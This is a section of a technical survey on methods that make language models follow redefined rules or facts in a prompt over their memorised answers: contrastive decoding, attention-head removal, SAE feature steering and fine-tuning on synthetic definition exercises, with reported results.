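These results assume each explanation in its pure form. In practice, a model might treat a redefinition as only partly relevant, which would make D small but positive. The added sentence could also strengthen the altered answer without changing how the model judges the scope. To separate misjudgement from outweighing, an experimenter would have to measure D before and after adding the sentence, and weaken recall in both cases.

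The second measurement could also miss a value that the model retrieves only at the end of the question, so an experimenter should repeat it at later positions. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses a related method to study contradictory facts. It blocks attention from the subject of the question to the supplied text up to a chosen layer. The same method could show when the model retrieves the new value of π. The first layer where D is positive would then show when that value begins to affect the answer.

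Asking for the first digit has another weakness. Some models, including Gemma-2, split numbers into separate digits, so a head that copies the start of 462 would produce 4 regardless of which digit was requested. Asking for the second digit distinguishes the three processes, because the learned answer is then 1, the altered answer is 6, and copying the start of the new value gives 4.

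## Interventions that make a model apply the new rule

Increasing the weight a model gives to the altered answer can reverse the result if the learned answer merely outweighs it. A model that can't work out the altered answer at all has to learn something new. Researchers have adjusted models' final scores, changed attention heads and other internal values, and trained models on new kinds of text. Most of the work on scores and internal values used altered facts, such as a false capital, rather than altered rules that require a calculation.

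### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method that works on a model's output and needs no training. For each new token, a program runs the model once with the full prompt and once without the part that carries the new information, which they call the context. It then combines the two sets of logits:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

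The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and an α of 0 gives ordinary decoding. For a Memo Trap item, the context is the instruction to end the quote with "heavy", and the second run contains only "Absence makes the heart grow". In this invented example, α is 1:

| Token | Logit without the instruction | Logit with the instruction | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fonder. | 10 | 9 | 2 × 9 − 10 = 8 |
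| heavy. | 4 | 7 | 2 × 7 − 4 = 10 |

The instruction cuts the lead of "fonder." from 6 to 2, so the answer doesn't change. After the adjustment, "heavy." leads by 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1.

With *a* for the prior preference and *b* for the effect of the instruction, as before, the ordinary logit difference is *a* − *b*. The adjusted one is

(1 + α)(a − b) − αa = a − (1 + α)b

The method therefore multiplies the effect of the instruction by 1 + α and leaves the prior unchanged. The altered answer scores higher when α is greater than *a*/*b* − 1. With *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, any α above 0.5 is enough. If *b* were 1, α would have to exceed 5, and if *b* were 0, no value would work. If the context moved the model towards the default answer, the adjustment would push it further in that direction.

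Context-aware decoding therefore works only if the context has already moved the answer in the right direction. It can help when recall outweighs the new rule, but not when the model did not encode the rule or does not use it to compute the answer.

It also amplifies every other effect of the context. Suppose the context raises the logit of "quote", a word in the instruction, from −5 to 3. Its adjusted logit is then 11, higher than that of "heavy". The same could happen with "Let π be 462. π times 2 is". If the definition raises the logit of 462 much more than that of 924, the method will favour 462, which is neither the default answer nor the right one.

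When a prompt demonstrates the rule through examples, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5" for off-by-one addition, removing them also removes the format, so the program would amplify both the rule and the format. Using standard examples, "1+1=2, 2+2=4", in the second run would isolate the rule better, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

#### Results on Memo Trap

Shi and colleagues used an α of 1 and counted a written answer as correct only if it matched exactly. They also tested altered facts with NQ-Swap, a set of questions in which a random name of the same type replaces the true answer in the supporting documents. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the prompt.

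| Model | Memo Trap, ordinary | Memo Trap, adjusted | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 32.5 | 44.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 |
| OPT 30B | 28.4 | 41.0 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 22.5 | 47.3 | 19.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 | 57.3 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 23.8 | 57.1 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 | 50.6 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 69.2 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
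| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

The method helped every model on both tests. Shi and colleagues report that the gain on Memo Trap grew with model size across seven OPT models, which fits the idea that larger models have stronger priors. But in the GPT-Neo and LLaMA pairs, the larger model gained less. In OPT and LLaMA, the larger model still scored lower than the smaller one when both used the method.

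These results are now mainly of historical interest. FLAN-T5, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, did better on Memo Trap without the method than any of the other models did with it. Longer reasoning raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini on Memo Trap and does not require access to the model's logits.

The main drawback is that the model must run twice for every token. The method also slightly lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy on questions with unaltered documents, from 85.5% to 82.5% for the larger model, perhaps because FLAN-T5 had seen those questions in training.

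### Removing or rescaling attention heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tried to weaken recall inside the model. They prompted the model with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly without the statement.

They used path patching to find the relevant heads. They ran the model again with the false capital replaced by a token that stands for an unknown word. Then they copied one head's output from that run into the original and measured how the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" changed. This gave each head a score for how much it contributes to the prompt's answer. They then set the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads to zero. Removing 5% of the heads (60 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL) usually worked well.

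The paper compares its method with context-aware decoding and with a one-sentence instruction to use the context and ignore memory. The figures below are averages over the eight models tested, which have 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Answers that followed the false statement (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3 |
| Instruction to use the context | 85.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 77.7 |
| Removing heads | 88.8 |
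| Removing heads and adding the instruction | 98.4 |

One sentence of instruction achieved most of the increase from 50.3% to 88.8% that Jin and colleagues emphasise. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B and LLaMA2-13B, the instruction worked better than removing heads. Combining the two brought every model to at least 95%, so head removal was most useful as an addition to a clear prompt.

The heads Jin and colleagues found with questions about capitals usually also worked for questions about languages, countries and continents. But removing heads could make a model give the new answer less often, as well as the old one. On questions about continents, OPT-1.3B's recalled answers fell from 19.2% to 1.6%, while answers that followed the prompt fell from 80.8% to 44.1%. More than half of its answers matched neither its memory nor the prompt. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect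 on the models' other abilities.

The method was also tested on ordinary questions with retrieved passages. Removing attention heads and adding an extra instruction together gave a reported average improvement of 6.2 percentage points in three models. Removing the heads alone gave 4.8 points, and the instruction alone gave 2.4.

#### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues found that which side some attention heads support depends on the kind of conflict, and that removing many heads can work less well than removing a few. Based on these findings, Fouilhé and colleagues doubt that changing a single head will reliably steer a model.

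To avoid both problems, Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE (Just Run Twice):

1. Score every head on four examples that cover several kinds of conflict, and keep only heads that never have the wrong effect in any of them. Some help when amplified and others when reversed.
2. Run the model on the new prompt without changes and save the outputs of the selected heads, typically five.
3. Run it again and add scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads.

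The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changing an early head can't alter the values the program adds to a later head. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 11 datasets and six models. Memo Trap is one of the datasets, so at least part of the evidence concerns an altered rule.

#### Heads and calculations

Both methods suit cases where recall outweighs an answer that the model can copy from the prompt. They could fail on altered arithmetic. If Gemma-2 does off-by-one addition by finding the ordinary sum, such as 6, and then adding 1, weakening whatever produces the 6 might also remove the number it needs to reach 7.

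Amplifying the function-induction heads might work better, since removing them stops the model from applying the altered rule. Similarly, removing false induction heads helps a model ignore mistaken labels, so an experimenter who wanted it to follow intentionally swapped labels would have to strengthen those heads instead. The work described here does not include either experiment.

### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

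An attention head can do several jobs, so removing it may affect more than one of them. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Ideally each feature represents a single thing. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used features to make a model rely more on its prompt or more on its memory:

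1. Give the model questions with passages that contradict what it knows, and sort the cases by whether it followed the passage or its memory.
2. Convert the residual stream at the last token into feature values, and keep the features that best predict which source the model used.
3. On a new prompt, reduce the features that go with the unwanted source and raise those that go with the wanted one.

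Two limits keep the third step from overshooting. To steer towards the prompt, let *z* be a feature's current value, *M* its average when the model followed memory, and *C* its average when the model followed the passage. For memory features and passage features respectively, the program calculates

amount removed = min(z, M)

amount added = max(C − z, 0)

If a memory feature has a value of 2 and an average of 5, the program removes 2, because there is no more to remove. If a passage feature has a value of 1 and an average of 4, the program adds 3. It multiplies both changes by a chosen strength and applies them to the residual stream.

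Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on altered facts. They report that their method was 10% more accurate than other ways of editing internal states and 15% more accurate than contrastive decoding methods, including context-aware decoding. It also beat worked examples by 7%. In Gemma-2, the edits used less than 0.05% of the available features in six layers.

The method needs a trained autoencoder for each layer, which many models lack. Autoencoders also reconstruct the model's internal state imperfectly. When the researchers replaced the whole state with the autoencoder's edited version, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so they kept the original state and added only the edits to it.

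#### Later steering methods

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (September 2026) describes a method that steers with even fewer features, around one key layer in each model. On one dataset, the search selected eight features in layers 24 to 28 of Gemma-2 9B and ten in layers 16 to 18 of Llama-3 8B. The researchers chose the settings on two datasets with simple name replacements, then applied them to FaithEval, where each false answer has a passage written for it. They report consistent improvement there too, which suggests that the features don't depend on one way of writing a false statement.

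*That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested steering on code generation and found that success depended on the task and on whether the researchers steered the model towards the prompt or towards its memory. The researchers suggest that much-practised knowledge forms strong internal representations, which make it easier to steer a model towards that knowledge. When the representations were weaker, steering towards the prompt was easier. If this is right, steering towards the prompt may be least effective where tests of altered rules need it most, on much-practised knowledge such as the value of π or base-10 addition.

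A strong intervention can also ruin an answer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example from experiments on conflicting instructions rather than altered rules. Steering stopped the model from using the past tense, as intended, but its reply no longer answered the question. A test that checked only the tense would have counted this as a success.

Feature steering may help a model that can produce the answer under the new rule but tends to give the memorised one, or a model that treats the prompt as irrelevant. There is little reason to expect it to supply a missing calculation, because the features in these studies predict which of two existing answers a model will give, and none encodes an instruction such as "add 2 when the units column carries".

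### Symbol tuning

Training changes the weights, so in principle it can give a model an ability it lacks. Symbol tuning was an early attempt to train models to learn from the examples in a prompt. Researchers fine-tune a model on labelled examples after replacing the usual labels with unrelated symbols. Because the symbols don't reveal the task, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of input.

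*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports results for versions of PaLM that Google had already fine-tuned on instructions. The table gives average accuracy (%) on prompts that included task instructions. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Usual labels, before | Usual labels, after | Unrelated labels, before | Unrelated labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
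| 8B | 63.9 | 57.6 | 42.4 | 58.2 |
| 62B | 74.3 | 75.5 | 57.0 | 71.4 |
| 540B | 82.2 | 84.4 | 70.7 | 80.0 |

Further ordinary instruction tuning raised accuracy with unrelated labels by only two or three points, so the symbols account for most of the gain. But training with the symbols lowered the smallest model's accuracy with the usual labels by more than six points. That model may have learned to rely on the examples and make less use of what the labels mean.

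Unrelated labels have no default meaning to override, so these scores show only that a model can learn to use examples better. To label favourable reviews "negative", it must also override the word's usual meaning.

### Learning to combine definitions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, studied how models come to apply rules from a prompt, then tried several kinds of training. In their test, each prompt defines endings for made-up words:

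- "small" adds -il and "big" adds -or;
- "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak.

The prompt also shows three combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete the fourth, "big many wug". The correct answer is wug-or-nak. A model that copies the ending of the closest example will answer wug-or-um. The words and endings change in every prompt, so memorised pairings don't help.

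Unlike in the other tasks, the wrong answer in this test comes from an example in the prompt, not from a rule learned in training. The test can therefore show whether a model can build an answer from new definitions, but not whether it can override a default rule.

#### Results for 17 models

The researchers compared the probabilities of the copied and correct forms. They also checked whether the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations, and whether the model could write it without being given options.

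| Model | Copied form's share of the two (%) | Correct form ranked first (%) | Correct form written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58 | 11 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 100 | 93 |

Of the 17 models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, six gave at least 70% to the copied form, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B usually favored the correct form.

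Yang and colleagues then blocked attention from the answer position to particular words. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the ending in the closest example made the model prefer the correct form to the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the word "many" in the question made the model prefer the copied form. The models that copy depend more on the example, and the others more on the question.

The copying models still encoded which value the question requested. When the researchers patched in the state for the other value, for example "one" instead of "many", three Pythia models wrote the corresponding form 59% to 69% of the time if it was already in the prompt, but at most 8% of the time if it was not. The models seem to have failed at building the answer, since they could use the requested value when a finished form was available.

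#### The order of development

To see how the ability develops, the researchers tested saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training.

| Training tokens | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Starts its answer with the requested made-up word |
| 76 billion | Usually applies the definition of the first ending |
| 224 billion | Writes combinations shown in the prompt at least half the time |
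| 338 billion | Usually applies the definition of the second ending |
| 336 to 630 billion | The question comes to affect the answer more than the closest example does |
| About 1.5 trillion | Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | Writes the missing combination at least 15% of the time |

OLMo-2 7B therefore had the separate parts long before it could combine them. Its use of the prompt also changed while its accuracy was still below chance, so a test that recorded only correct answers would have missed the change. The exact timing depends on the thresholds, and a 15% success rate is a low threshold.

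The evidence for a general order is mixed. Of the 17 training runs the researchers followed, seven ended with above-chance accuracy. In all seven, the question had more influence than the example by the time accuracy first rose above chance, but only three runs met all six of the researchers' criteria for the sequence. Two of those three used OLMo models from the same developer. In one older OLMo run, the balance between the question and the example kept shifting until after accuracy had risen.

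The order also changed with the task and the training. When the prompts used codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2 7B could write missing combinations before it reliably wrote the ones it had been shown. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose at the same time as the change in influence or slightly before it. The sequence in the table therefore occurred in some training runs, but models can learn the task without it.

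#### Suppressing copying

The researchers tested whether suppressing copying would make the model produce the correct answer. They continued training SmolLM2-360M, a small model, on about a billion tokens and added a penalty whenever any of ten copying heads attended to the ending in the closest example. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about a third to less than 1%, but the model never wrote the missing form, which suggests that copying was not the only obstacle.

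The penalty didn't stop all copying. The closest ending still influenced the answer more than the question did, so other components must have carried that influence. But a separate experiment with Pythia 2.8B supports the same conclusion. When the researchers supplied the rest of the word, disrupting 16 induction heads raised the share of correct second endings from 18% to 49%. The model's success at writing the whole missing form rose only from 5% to 11%, because removing a wrong answer isn't enough if the model can't reliably produce the right one. Its success with combinations already in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%.

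#### Synthetic documents

The researchers next tried adding different material to the training text. Each model saw about a billion more tokens.

| Model and added training material | Copied form's share (%) | Missing form written (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary text only | About 84 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, real passages that define and use a term | About 84 | 1.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, synthetic documents | 0.6 | 99.4 |
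| SmolLM2-360M, synthetic documents with an unseen combination | 13–27 | 71–84 |
| SmolLM2-360M, synthetic documents with every combination shown | 19–27 | 65–77 |

The synthetic documents define endings for made-up words and contain questions about combinations, with answers. They replaced only 3% of the training text. After 50 million tokens, SmolLM2-1.7B already wrote the missing form 56% of the time, and its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

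Real passages that merely contained definitions had no effect. Practice at answering questions from temporary definitions seems to be what helps. The last two rows suggest that this practice doesn't have to include unseen combinations, since the smaller model also learned to produce unseen combinations from documents in which every requested combination appeared with another word.

The gain carried over only to similar tests. The training documents have the same format as the original test but use different words and endings. SmolLM2-1.7B also improved when the test used codes or real endings from Southern Quechua, but its scores on five less similar tasks each changed by no more than three percentage points. When the researchers trained small add-on weights for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all five wrote at least 91% of the missing forms. One of them, OLMo-2, lost 17 to 22 points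 on SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions.

The synthetic documents didn't help with swapped labels either. SmolLM2-1.7B lost 3.2 points on film reviews and 1.5 on news topics when the labels were swapped. One reason may be that made-up endings never conflict with a familiar meaning, so the model got no practice at setting aside meanings it had already learned.

#### Definition exercises

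Yang and colleagues had more success with reassigned labels when they trained instead on real documents that a language model had rewritten as exercises. Each exercise defines a label, term or rule and follows it with a question that depends on the definition. In one, California is called Wisconsin and Wisconsin is called Washington, and the model must give California's new name. The altered rule is stated in the exercise, but it conflicts with the names the model has already learned.

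The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a copy trained on the original documents. They then tested both models on datasets that didn't appear in the exercises.

| Labels in the prompt | Gain from the exercises (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Made-up, question types (TREC) | 17.6 |
| Made-up, encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 17.2 |
| Made-up, question topics (Yahoo) | 3.7 |
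| Usual labels exchanged with one another, same datasets | 3.6 to 13.6 |

The exchanged labels are the stronger test because the model has to use each label against its usual meaning. The gains on exchanged labels are good evidence that training can make a small model follow an altered rule more often. In the larger SmolLM3-3B, performance with made-up labels also improved, by 14.4 points on TREC and 6.1 on Yahoo.

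The exercises did not change results on the made-up-word test, where the model still tended to copy and almost never wrote the missing form. Scores on some other reasoning tasks fell. On one task from the bAbI collection of short reasoning problems, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 3.6 points and SmolLM3-3B lost 6.3.

Following a reassigned label and building a new combination thus seem to need different practice, at least in models of this size. For base-8 addition, this suggests training on sums in many invented bases, with the rule stated each time, rather than relying on exercises with renamed states. Testing the model on a base it never saw in training would show whether it had learned to use the stated rule.

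### Accepting false context

A model that sets aside its learned answers more readily may also repeat more false claims from its prompt. In the experiments on altered facts, setting aside the learned answer means repeating a false one. When Jin and colleagues raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88.8%, they made models more likely to say that Rome is the capital of France. Likewise, a model that scores higher on NQ-Swap repeats more wrong names from corrupted documents.

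Many models already tend to follow the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Zhao and colleagues cite another in which most models relied on memory in fewer than 10% of conflicts. Training or instructing such models to favour the prompt more in general would help little on simple facts, and could make them accept the few errors they now reject.

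Making a model favor recalled answers instead has a similar drawback. Jin and colleagues raised the average share of recalled answers from 49.7% to 93.7% by removing the heads that support the prompt's answer. This would protect a model from a false document, but it would probably also make the model ignore "let π be 462". Simply asking the models to rely on memory lowered the share of recalled answers to about 21%.

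Developers can apply decoding and steering methods selectively, but they need a way to choose the prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect a conflict between a passage and the model's memory from the middle layers of Llama-2 7B and Gemma-2 9B. Detecting a conflict doesn't show that the user intended it, since a deliberate redefinition of π and a textbook misprint might both trigger the classifier.

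Training is harder to switch off. Definition exercises reward a model for following whatever the prompt defines, which might also make it more likely to accept false claims. Yang and colleagues didn't test their models for this, but the risk is plausible because most of the models that Wu, Court and Elsner tested used a new word meaning even after being told to ignore it.

A fair test would use the same statement in two prompts. The first would say "For this exercise, the capital of Poland is London", and the second would include the sentence as an error in a document and ask for the real capital. The model should answer London to the first and Warsaw to the second. An intervention that raises the first score without changing the second has improved the model's ability to recognise when a new rule applies, but one that also lowers the second has only made the model more compliant.
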